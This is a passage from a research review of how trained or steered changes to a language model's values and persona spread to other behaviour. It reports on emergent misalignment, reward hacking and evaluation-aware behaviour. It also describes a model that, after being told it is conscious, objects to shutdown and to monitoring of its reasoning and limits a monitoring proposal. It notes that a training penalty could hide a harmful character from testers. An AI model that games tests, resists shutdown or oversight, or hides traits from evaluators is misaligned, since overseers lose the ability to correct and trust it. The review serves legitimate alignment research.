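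The researchers chose these features for their effect on misalignment, so a strong effect isn't surprising in itself. The texts that activate the features are better evidence for the persona view, because the researchers didn't use them to choose the features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and adding a single one raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They also searched a million pretraining documents for the features' likely sources and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

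Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers. These models sometimes referred in their written reasoning to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number, so it can't describe a character the way thousands of written answers can. The researchers take this as a sign that the character already existed in the model.

Training on bad answers produced broad misalignment about as often in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. Losing earlier safety training therefore can't explain the effect in the model that never had any.

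Models seem to have several bad personas. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

A model's persona can also shift before its behavior does. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

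Restoring the assistant's general character took little retraining. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate of misalignment to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so restoring the general character did not fully remove the narrow habit.

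### Distance from the default persona

A model can play different characters in different contexts, so a change to one character need not affect the others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that did spread. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures when a system prompt asked for a nerdy persona, and its chatbot then mentioned goblins under other personas too.

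Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences its behavior under every system prompt, and that each prompt adds a local persona. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behavior everywhere, while training that changes a local persona should mostly affect behavior under that prompt. The farther the training context is from the default persona, the less widely the change should spread.

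To measure the distance, they gave the model 10,000 web texts under a system prompt $s$ and averaged its activations at the last input token. This gives a vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ for each layer $\ell$. They did the same with no added system prompt, written $s_\emptyset$, and compared the two over a band $\mathcal{L}$ of middle layers:

$$d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\big)\Big]$$

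The distance is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. Narrowness is the rate of the learned behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, models trained to mention goblins under certain persona prompts did so in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others, so the narrowness was 63.4 percentage points.

The researchers taught four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's arithmetic, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They fine-tuned two models on each behavior with each of 15 system prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an angel or an amnesiac, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

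Contexts with greater distance before training tended to keep the behavior narrower afterward. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. It varied between behaviors, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank contexts, not to forecast how far a behavior will spread.

They also reduced the distance directly, from 0.0221 to 0.0014, by training a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to continue 8,000 web texts as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it reward hacking under that prompt, the behavior spread almost completely, and narrowness was about zero instead of 18.5 points. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

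Some of these changes may come from the extra training itself. When the researchers made two unrelated personas more alike, the playful mentor's distance hardly changed, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points.

It is also unclear whether the distance measures persona specifically. One of the prompts is a string of gibberish, which has a distance even though it describes no character. The behaviors include a verbal tic and a habit of brevity, so the pattern may apply to anything a model learns in an unusual context.

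### Confining a change to its context

The theory suggests a way to stop a change from spreading, which is to protect the default persona during training. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f_\theta$ the one in training. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

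The first term teaches the behavior under the training prompt. The second measures how far the model's answers without an added prompt have moved from the original ones. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of answers that showed the behavior under the training prompt, then under other prompts:

| Model, behavior and training prompt | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
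| Qwen, goblins, "helpful assistant" | 56.0, then 39.4 | 61.0, then 4.5 |
| Qwen, reward hacking, "helpful assistant" | 69.0, then 69.5 | 74.2, then 10.7 |
| Llama, misaligned answers, a session number | 57.1, then 48.8 | 68.8, then 3.3 |
| Llama, misaligned answers, a homunculus | 67.0, then 27.7 | 61.1, then 2.4 |

The penalty applied only when there was no added prompt, but the behavior also became rarer under prompts that training did not include. This supports the idea of a shared default persona.

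The last two rows show emergent misalignment in models trained on risky financial advice. The percentages are for unrelated questions. With the penalty, the models kept the broadly harmful character but mostly showed it only when the trigger appeared. Someone could therefore also use the penalty to hide that character from testers.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it write its own test. Without the penalty, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With a version of the penalty adapted to reinforcement learning, it did so in at most 0.2% of answers, even under the training prompt, and kept most of its gain in coding accuracy. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, and the penalty made it less likely to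 try cheating.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting limits spread by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer leaves the training answers unchanged and removes the instruction after training. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

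On the persona view, an assistant that uses Spanish on request has revealed no preference for Spanish. If the user requests insecure code, all three assistants in the table above are about equally likely to write it, so the probability of each assistant hardly changes. *Inoculation Prompting* offers the related explanation that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

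The instruction works only if it describes the trait. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. An instruction about subtle errors in code also worked. A very similar one that didn't mention errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without the penalty, strings of letters or numbers also confined misalignment less well than the homunculus did.

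An instruction can also get its meaning from earlier training. Researchers taught a model that a character named Bob answers in Spanish and one named Alice answers in capital letters. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals.

An inoculated model can still learn a character but show it mainly in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the dataset of harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, using an instruction during training. An instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. An instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have reduced it to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% under some other system prompts. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the model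 identified itself as Hitler 90% of the time.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behavior when their activations were closer to those for the training instruction. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted this less well.

Some of these triggers are hard to explain by what a character would do. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented word for a quarantined setting and used it in the training instructions. Later prompts containing the word often brought back misaligned behavior, even when they negated the instruction. An assistant told it isn't in quarantine has no reason to act as if it were, so the behavior seems to have become attached to the word itself.

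### From a claim about itself to new preferences

A model can also learn something new about its own character. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it said that it was conscious and had feelings, while still identifying as an AI. They then tested the model for 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data.

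The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said that AI models deserve moral consideration. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It remained helpful, acted on these preferences only when asked for its own contribution, and expressed more empathy toward people. Two open models changed in the same directions, but less. Telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than the training.

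In this case, a change to a factual claim came with new preferences. "I am conscious" is a factual claim, and by itself it doesn't imply that being shut down is bad. But much of the rest does follow, as one reader of the post argued, if we add the premise that a conscious being's wishes deserve respect. On this account, the factual change led to the new preferences through a moral belief the model already held. Alternatively, the model may have adopted the whole character of a conscious AI, including wishes that such characters tend to have in stories.

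A simple drift toward human traits explains the results less well. The model showed no clear change in its stated desire for a physical body, and a separate model trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. Researchers could distinguish between the other two explanations by training a model to say that some other AI system is conscious. If the preferences come from a moral premise, the model should also object to shutting that system down.

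Training a model to express feelings seems to change little else about its abilities. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports on five small models that researchers rewarded for human-like answers, such as expressing anxiety about ceasing to exist. All five scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions than copies rewarded for the opposite, but they answered correctly slightly more often than those copies when a user suggested a wrong answer.

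### What the persona view doesn't explain

The persona view predicts that traits will change together, and they often do. But Hunter and colleagues found differences between training methods that don't fit the idea that training on a trait is simply evidence about a character. By that account, any method that teaches cooperation should produce much the same cooperative character.

A defender could reply that the methods supply different evidence. Written demonstrations contain many incidental clues about their author, while in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers. One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this reply. Models without safety training became much more misaligned than safety-trained ones under reinforcement learning, but the two kinds became about equally misaligned when trained on supplied answers. The researchers suggest that the model's initial character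 matters more when it writes its own training answers.

The evidence that training data give about the assistant can't fully explain how far a trait spreads. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained different layers on identical unsafe answers, the behavior spread by different amounts. So the spread of a trait also depends on where in the model training stores it.

### Are facts tied to a persona too?

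Some of a model's factual answers depend on its persona. After GPT-4.1 picked up a 19th-century persona from training on archaic bird names, it could give the number of US states as 38. Nobody had edited that fact, and the correct number, 50, was presumably still stored in the model. A fact in the prompt can also determine which norms the model follows. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to respond like the good robot in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil robot from the first film.

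Facts about the assistant are a special case because they can change how the model acts. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it could tell that someone was evaluating it.

It is less clear whether an ordinary factual edit, such as one that places Rome in France, also depends on the persona. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Similarly, a factual edit could change what the model represents as true, in which case every character it plays should repeat the new claim, or it could change only what the assistant says.

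Documents like those of Slocum and colleagues seem more likely than chat examples to change what the model represents as true, rather than only what the assistant says.

Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether factual edits depend on persona, but Zhao and colleagues' method would suit such a test. Researchers could teach a model that Rome is in France through chats under one unusual persona, then ask about Rome and the Colosseum under fourteen others. If the edit were as narrowly confined to its persona as the goblins were, factual edits would depend on context much as norms do. If it appeared under every persona while a moral judgment taught the same way did not, facts and norms would differ in how far they spread across personas.

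## Steering vectors and leakage between values

Training a model on a norm also causes drift, so it is hard to tell which side effects come from the norm itself. Steering vectors avoid this problem because they change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Researchers have used them to test whether strengthening one human value in a model also strengthens the values that correlate with it in people.

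### How a steering vector works

A steering vector for benevolence is the difference between a model's average activations, in one layer, for answers that express benevolence and for answers to the same questions that don't. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses pairs of short pieces of advice. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the step of adding the vector as

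$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the difference scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

If a layer had only two numbers, with averages of $(5, 3)$ for the benevolent answers and $(2, -1)$ for the others, the difference would be $(3, 4)$ and $v$ would be $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha\bar{n} = 2$, an activation of $(1, 1)$ would become $(2.2, 2.6)$.

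Steering doesn't train the model, so any change in another value has to come from how the model already uses the steered direction. Disturbing the activations has little effect by itself. When Ong and colleagues steered models in random directions, behavior scores changed by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. But if the benevolent answers used to compute the vector are also longer or more agreeable than the others, the vector will include those differences too.

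### A map of human values

To say whether a change has spread to neighboring values, researchers need a map of which values are neighbors. Most use the one by Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, which describes ten values that people in all cultures recognize. Nine of them fall into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
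| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social rules), tradition (respect for customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth, hedonism, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement.

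Schwartz arranges compatible and conflicting values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. He cites evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

The conflicts are practical. Someone can value both achievement and benevolence without logical contradiction, but pursuing their own success may get in the way of helping others. The circle therefore only predicts what would change after a value edit if the model's values were organized like a person's. It doesn't determine what must change, as logic does for many facts.

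### Measuring leakage

*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* defines value leakage as an unintended rise in one value when a developer steers toward another. Let $S_j$ be the share of answers that favor value $j$, $M$ the original model and $M_i$ the model steered toward value $i$. The normalized leakage ratio divides the leakage by the rise that the same method achieves when it targets $j$ directly:

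$$\mathrm{NLR}_{j,i} = \frac{\max\big(S_j(M_i) - S_j(M),\ 0\big)}{S_j(M_j) - S_j(M)}$$

For example, the original Llama-3-8B favored achievement in 6% of its answers, and steering it toward achievement with a vector raised this to 28%, a gain of 22 percentage points. If steering toward security raised the share favoring achievement from 6% to 17%, the leakage would be 11 points and the ratio of leakage to gain would be $11/22 = 0.5$.

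The researchers compared ConVA, a dense method that adds a vector to the layer's whole activation, with their own sparse method, NeVA. NeVA changes only the neurons (small units within a layer) whose output points most strongly toward or against the value, usually 3% of neurons. At the usual strength, it multiplies each selected neuron's activation by 1.9 if the neuron currently supports the value and by 0.1 if it works against it.

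Each of the ten values had 100 dilemma questions, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer favored the value. The average ratio was 0.673 for the dense vector and about 40% lower, at 0.402, for the sparse edits.

The true reduction may be smaller. The paper's value-by-value results do average 0.402 for the sparse edits, but only about 0.58 for the dense vector. Hedonism and conformity account for 44% of the dense vector's total. The dense vector hardly strengthened conformity even when targeting it, so dividing by that small gain produced ratios as high as 3.25.

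The ratio also favors whichever method is better at reaching its target. The sparse edits raised achievement to 52%, a gain of 46 points, so 11 points of leakage would give a ratio of only 0.24. The sparse edits had the lower ratio for achievement but leaked more into it in percentage points. Converting the ratios back into points shows that steering toward the other nine values raised achievement by an average of about 12 points with the sparse edits and 8 points with the dense vector.

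The questions may also account for some of the leakage. In the paper's examples, the user asks whether someone should do what fits the value, such as "Should David help his friend move?" An answer that weighs both sides doesn't count as favoring the value. A vector that only made the model more decisive and more inclined to say yes would therefore raise the scores for all ten values, including opposed ones.

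The ratio also ignores decreases, so it can't show whether opposed values fell, as Schwartz's circle predicts they would. All the scores come from one judge and from single answers, so the measured leakage might differ with another judge or over a long conversation.

### Does leakage stay within a group?

The researchers also calculated what share of the leakage into each group came from steering toward other values in the same group. The paper's definition of leakage excludes the rise in the target value itself, so each value can receive leakage from nine others. For a value in a group of three, two of those nine are in its own group, so the share expected by chance is $2/9 \approx 0.22$. For a group of two, it is $1/9 \approx 0.11$.

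| Group | Expected from size | Dense vector | Sparse edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.11, or 0.22 with hedonism | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.11, or 0.22 with hedonism | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Conservation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

By these figures, leakage from the sparse edits closely matches the human groups, while leakage from the dense vector matches them only weakly, and hardly at all for conservation.

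The group figures don't agree with the value-by-value results. With the sparse edits, universalism received 22% of its leakage from benevolence, and benevolence received 20% of its leakage from universalism. The share for the two values combined should lie between these two figures, but the group table gives 61%. Counting the targets' own gains would raise the two shares only to 37% and 30%.

The methods differ much less in the value-by-value results. With hedonism excluded, the dense vector's ratio averaged 1.08 between values in the same group and 0.43 between values in different groups. The sparse edits averaged 0.83 and 0.36. Both methods leaked more than twice as much within groups as across them, although the dense vector's result depends heavily on the inflated ratios for conformity.

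Both methods also strengthened some opposed values. Steering toward stimulation with the dense vector raised tradition 2.2 times as much as steering toward tradition did. With the sparse edits, the ratio for this pair was 0.40. But steering toward achievement raised benevolence slightly more with the sparse edits (0.79) than with the dense vector (0.67).

### The method affects the pattern

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Steering Geometry* that the method determines how closely the spread follows the human map. They used seven methods to build vectors for all 20 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory. Four methods start from the difference between activations for contrasting answers. The other three adjust a vector, or estimate the adjustment, to make the desired answers more likely.

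If the 20 values are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 18 degrees. The theory then predicts a similarity of $\cos 18^\circ \approx 0.95$ between neighbors, 0 between values five steps apart and $-1$ between opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these predictions with the similarities between the vectors in Qwen3.5-9B. These are the rank correlations for five of the methods:

| Method | How it finds the direction | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
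|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Difference between contrasting answers, using sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Plain difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| BiPO | Optimized to prefer the desired answers | 0.12 | $-0.01$ |
| OPT | Optimized to make the desired answers likely | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimated effect of one training step | 0.03 | $-0.06$ |

The optimized vectors worked about as well on their targets, so a vector can strengthen a value without following the human map at all.

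The researchers also steered the models toward each value and measured how often they chose answers that fit the other 19. To remove general effects, they subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average change in each measured value, which is similar to subtracting drift from trained spillover. Compatible values then tended to rise and opposing ones to fall under the contrast-based methods, but there was little sign of this pattern with the optimized vectors.

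Contrast-based vectors might follow the circle only because the examples used to build them do. A real argument often expresses several values at once, so the examples for benevolence and universalism may overlap. When Abootorabi and colleagues favored examples labeled with a single value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained. It also remained when they reworded all the questions and answers.

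*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement by comparing the directions for values a model expresses on its own with those for values it expresses when prompted. Their shared part formed clusters that matched Schwartz's groups, but the part that differed showed no circular arrangement.

Larger models of the same family followed the circle more closely. Instruction training weakened the pattern, and even the best correlation was only about 0.5, so human values are only a partial guide to a model's values. This may be partly why the spillover from training on demonstrations only loosely matched human psychology.

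### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same idea in 2025 to character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Each trait's direction, called a persona vector, is again the difference between average activations for two contrasting groups. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can find a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use these vectors to strengthen or weaken traits, or to monitor a model's character, much as they can with persona features.

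*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when persona vectors were combined, two traits interfered destructively only if steering could change both. Traits that a model already showed by default stayed stable.

Persona vectors can also limit what a model learns from bad training data. In preventative steering, a developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

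Chen and Andy Arditi recommended this method because it preserved models' general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else it changed. They trained three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at various strengths. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across strengths, and the answers stayed coherent.

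The largest effect was on something the vector didn't target. These are the results for hallucination, in percent, where compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answered on one standard test:

| Model | Compliance without steering | Compliance at full strength | Hallucination score at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
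| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The models still hallucinated most of the time but became much less likely to answer harmful requests. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that the vector partly prevented this. For comparison, Llama complied with only 8% of harmful requests after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may overlap with the model's representation of refusal, or adding a strong vector may have made training less effective overall. Training with a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

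For sycophancy, the changes were smaller. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, an unchanged knowledge score doesn't show that steering has left a model's other norms intact.

### Side effects across 67 behaviors

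Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering more broadly. They scored 67 behaviors in three models and steered each model toward the 47 to 52 behaviors that a vector could reliably strengthen. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale.

Most of the 67 behaviors concern the manner of an answer, such as concision or initiative. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Some of what looks like spread between norms could therefore be a change in how much the model writes or explains. But length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this trade-off.

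Descriptions of the behaviors barely predicted side effects, with a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10. Liu and colleagues found a similar result for trained values. Similarity between the steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric and the effects often weren't. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

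This can happen because the direction that produces a behavior may differ from the direction that reveals it. Let $v$ be the steering vector and $r$ a probe that detects the behavior. If we ignore what later layers do, steering toward $A$ changes $B$ by $v_A \cdot r_B$. Suppose that $A$ is thoroughness, with $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $r_A = (1, -1)$, and that $B$ is disclosing uncertainty, with $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Then

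$$v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_B \cdot r_A = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$$

The similarity between the two vectors is $v_A \cdot v_B = 0.6$, which wrongly suggests that each behavior should strengthen the other.

Ong and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary, unsteered text to forecast steering's side effects, adding an estimate of how later layers transform the vector. For the side effects predicted to be strongest, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93), but human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviors.

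*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) examined moral and political norms more directly. The researchers steered three models to reduce refusals, bias or hallucination, then tested other kinds of behavior. Weakening refusals often worsened judgments about everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Making fewer false claims implies neither shift, and the inconsistent direction suggests that the link is specific to each model.

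### Steering a fact

Researchers have also tried steering vectors on facts. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, compared a plain vector, built from a prompt for the old fact and one for the new, with the weight editor ROME and a more flexible steering method of their own. SAKE uses about 100 rewordings of the edited fact and, for tests of its consequences, examples of those consequences too. It also checks whether a prompt concerns the edited fact and leaves the model alone if it doesn't. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, in percent correct. The last three columns come from RippleEdits:

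| Method | Reworded fact | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector | 33.7 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 59.4 |
| ROME | 68.2 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 29.9 |
| SAKE | 82.0 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 56.9 |

The plain vector produced the new fact 90% of the time for the original wording but only a third of the time for rewordings. Its effect was therefore much narrower than that of the value vectors, which affect answers to many different questions. But when a prompt raised doubts about the new fact or suggested the old one, Llama with the vector still gave the new answer at least 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% after a ROME edit.

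SAKE's advantage over ROME may not be reliable. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested both methods on 120 edits to the same Llama model. SAKE installed the new fact 47% of the time, compared with 99% for ROME, and scored 13% on the first kind of composition, compared with 20% for ROME. SAKE did better on the second kind, scoring 24% to ROME's 4%.

A single vector probably suits values better than facts because changing a value means changing many answers in much the same way. Adding more concern for achievement makes sense whether the question is about a job or a holiday. But if an edit moves Rome to France, the model has to answer "France" to one question and "French" to another, so pushing every answer in the same direction won't work. SAKE can change different activations in different ways. When Scialanga and colleagues replaced these varying changes with a constant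 vector but kept the same examples, Llama's score on the first kind of composition fell from 44% to 21%, while GPT-2 XL's fell only from 50% to 48%.

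## How to map the reach of a normative change

How far a normative change spreads depends on the model, the data and the method, so a developer has to measure it for each change. Forecasts are not accurate enough to replace measurement. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training on one trait would affect others, one of its best sets of forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the effect only 64% of the time.

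The precautions that researchers have taken in these studies can be combined into a method with five steps:

1. Before making the change, write down which behavior should change, which should stay the same and which could reasonably do either.
2. Write test questions, or probes, at increasing distance from the change.
3. Score the original model and the changed model on every probe.
4. Repeat the test with other random seeds, a second judge and at least one other way of making the change.
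5. Train another copy of the model on neutral data and subtract the changes that appear in it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model to be more candid, meaning that it tells users unwelcome things that matter to them. The developer trains it on frank answers to people who ask for feedback on an essay, and decides that this candor should extend to any work or plan a user shares and to the model's own work, but not to people looking for comfort. Reasonable people disagree about whether the model should offer criticism nobody asked for, so the developer measures that behavior without counting it as a success or a failure.

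The table shows one probe at each distance. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of answers that show the behavior:

| Probe | Goal | Before | After candor training | After neutral training | Raw change | Change minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: criticizes a weak essay when the user asks in other words | Up | 40 | 85 | 42 | +45 | +43 |
| Specific case: points out the flaw in a business plan | Up | 45 | 75 | 44 | +30 | +31 |
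| Parent principle (honesty): admits that it didn't check a source | Up | 70 | 76 | 66 | +6 | +10 |
| Sibling value (humility): says how unsure it is | Same | 50 | 38 | 51 | −12 | −13 |
| Opposed value (tact): comforts a grieving user | Same | 90 | 70 | 74 | −20 | −4 |
| Unrelated trait: helps with a harmful request | Same | 5 | 17 | 16 | +12 | +1 |
| Action with tools: reports a failed test to a client | Up | 60 | 60 | 48 | 0 | +12 |

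The developer would conclude from the raw changes that candor training made the model less comforting and less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that it had no effect on tool use. Subtracting drift changes all three conclusions. Neutral training reduced comfort and refusals nearly as much, so candor explains little of either decline. In tool use, neutral training made the model less likely to report a failed test, and candor training seems to have prevented that.

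The loss of humility remains after the subtraction, so it probably comes from the candor data. The frank answers in that data may also have been overconfident, in which case the developer could rewrite them to admit more doubt. The raw changes still matter for deciding whether to release the model.

The score before training cancels out of the last column, which is just the difference between the two trained copies. For comfort, this is $70 - 74 = -4$. If each percentage comes from 100 independent answers, the standard error of that difference is

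$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

or about 6 points, so a change of 4 points could easily be chance. Even the 12-point effect on reporting failed tests is less than twice its standard error. With 400 answers per probe, that standard error would fall to about 3.5 points, and the effect would be fairly clear. The answers should come from many different questions, and the developer should train several copies, because this calculation leaves out differences between training runs.

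### Choosing probes and neutral data

A probe is hard to interpret if the candid answer is also the ruder or longer one. Hunter and colleagues wrote a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each question, then scored both on every other trait to find which questions had this problem and needed replacing.

Some probes belong in every test. One should measure how much the model validates users, because validation increased with every value that Arora and colleagues targeted. If the targeted value is candor, an increase in validation would be a direct sign of failure.

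The choice of neutral data can change the result considerably. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model that had learned compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of it. Further training on general helpfulness data reduced the score to 35.7%, while training on code resulted in 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. A researcher using the helpfulness data as the neutral set would estimate a drift of about −25 points, and one using the code would find no significant drift.

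The best neutral data for the candor example would therefore be ordinary feedback on the same essays, written by the same model at about the same length. If a second neutral dataset gives a very different result, the developer should report both.

A developer who trains many traits can also estimate drift for each one from the average effect of the others. The two estimates correlated at only 0.46 in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, so they are not interchangeable. Subtracting averages, as Abootorabi and colleagues did for steering, removes general effects without neutral data, but it would also hide a real side effect shared by all the target values.

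Before training, a developer can roughly forecast the spillover by running the probes with a system prompt that asks for candor. The developer can also put eight examples in the prompt, but in Hunter and colleagues' tests this predicted the spillover from training much better for a base model (a correlation of 0.67) than for its instruction-trained version (0.16).

### Predicting the rate on another topic

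A developer can't write probes for every topic that users might raise. The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between a trait's rates on two topics offers a partial shortcut. To find its intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, someone must first measure both topics in other models that had the same kind of training. Suppose that two earlier models learned candor from feedback on essays, and that the developer wants to know how candid a new model will be about users' health. These numbers are also invented, with each rate's position on the bell curve, $\Phi^{-1}$, in parentheses:

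| Model | Candid about essays | Candid about health |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model A | 31% (−0.5) | 16% (−1.0) |
| Earlier model B | 69% (0.5) | 31% (−0.5) |
| New model | 93% (1.5) | To be predicted |

From model A to model B, the essay value rises by 1 and the health value by 0.5, so $\beta = 0.5$. The line passes through both points if $\alpha = -0.75$. For the new model,

$$\Phi(-0.75 + 0.5 \times 1.5) = \Phi(0) = 50\%$$

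The relationship is not linear in percentages. From model A to model B, candor about essays rises by 38 points and candor about health by 15. From model B to the new model, candor about essays rises by only 24 points, but candor about health is predicted to rise by 19. Training a model until it almost always shows a trait on one topic can therefore make the trait spread disproportionately to other topics.

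In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, the typical error for a model left out of the calibration was about 10 percentage points, so a prediction of 50% means roughly 40% to 60%. The predictions explained more than half of the variation in 72 of 90 tests, and they were better for sycophancy than for unsafe advice. The researchers varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so the models ranged from barely changed to thoroughly changed. The predictions would probably look less impressive among models with similar training.

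The method did worst with OLMo-3-7B. After this model was trained on unsafe sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. For cooking advice, the line from the other models was off by 14.3 points, worse than guessing OLMo's own average.

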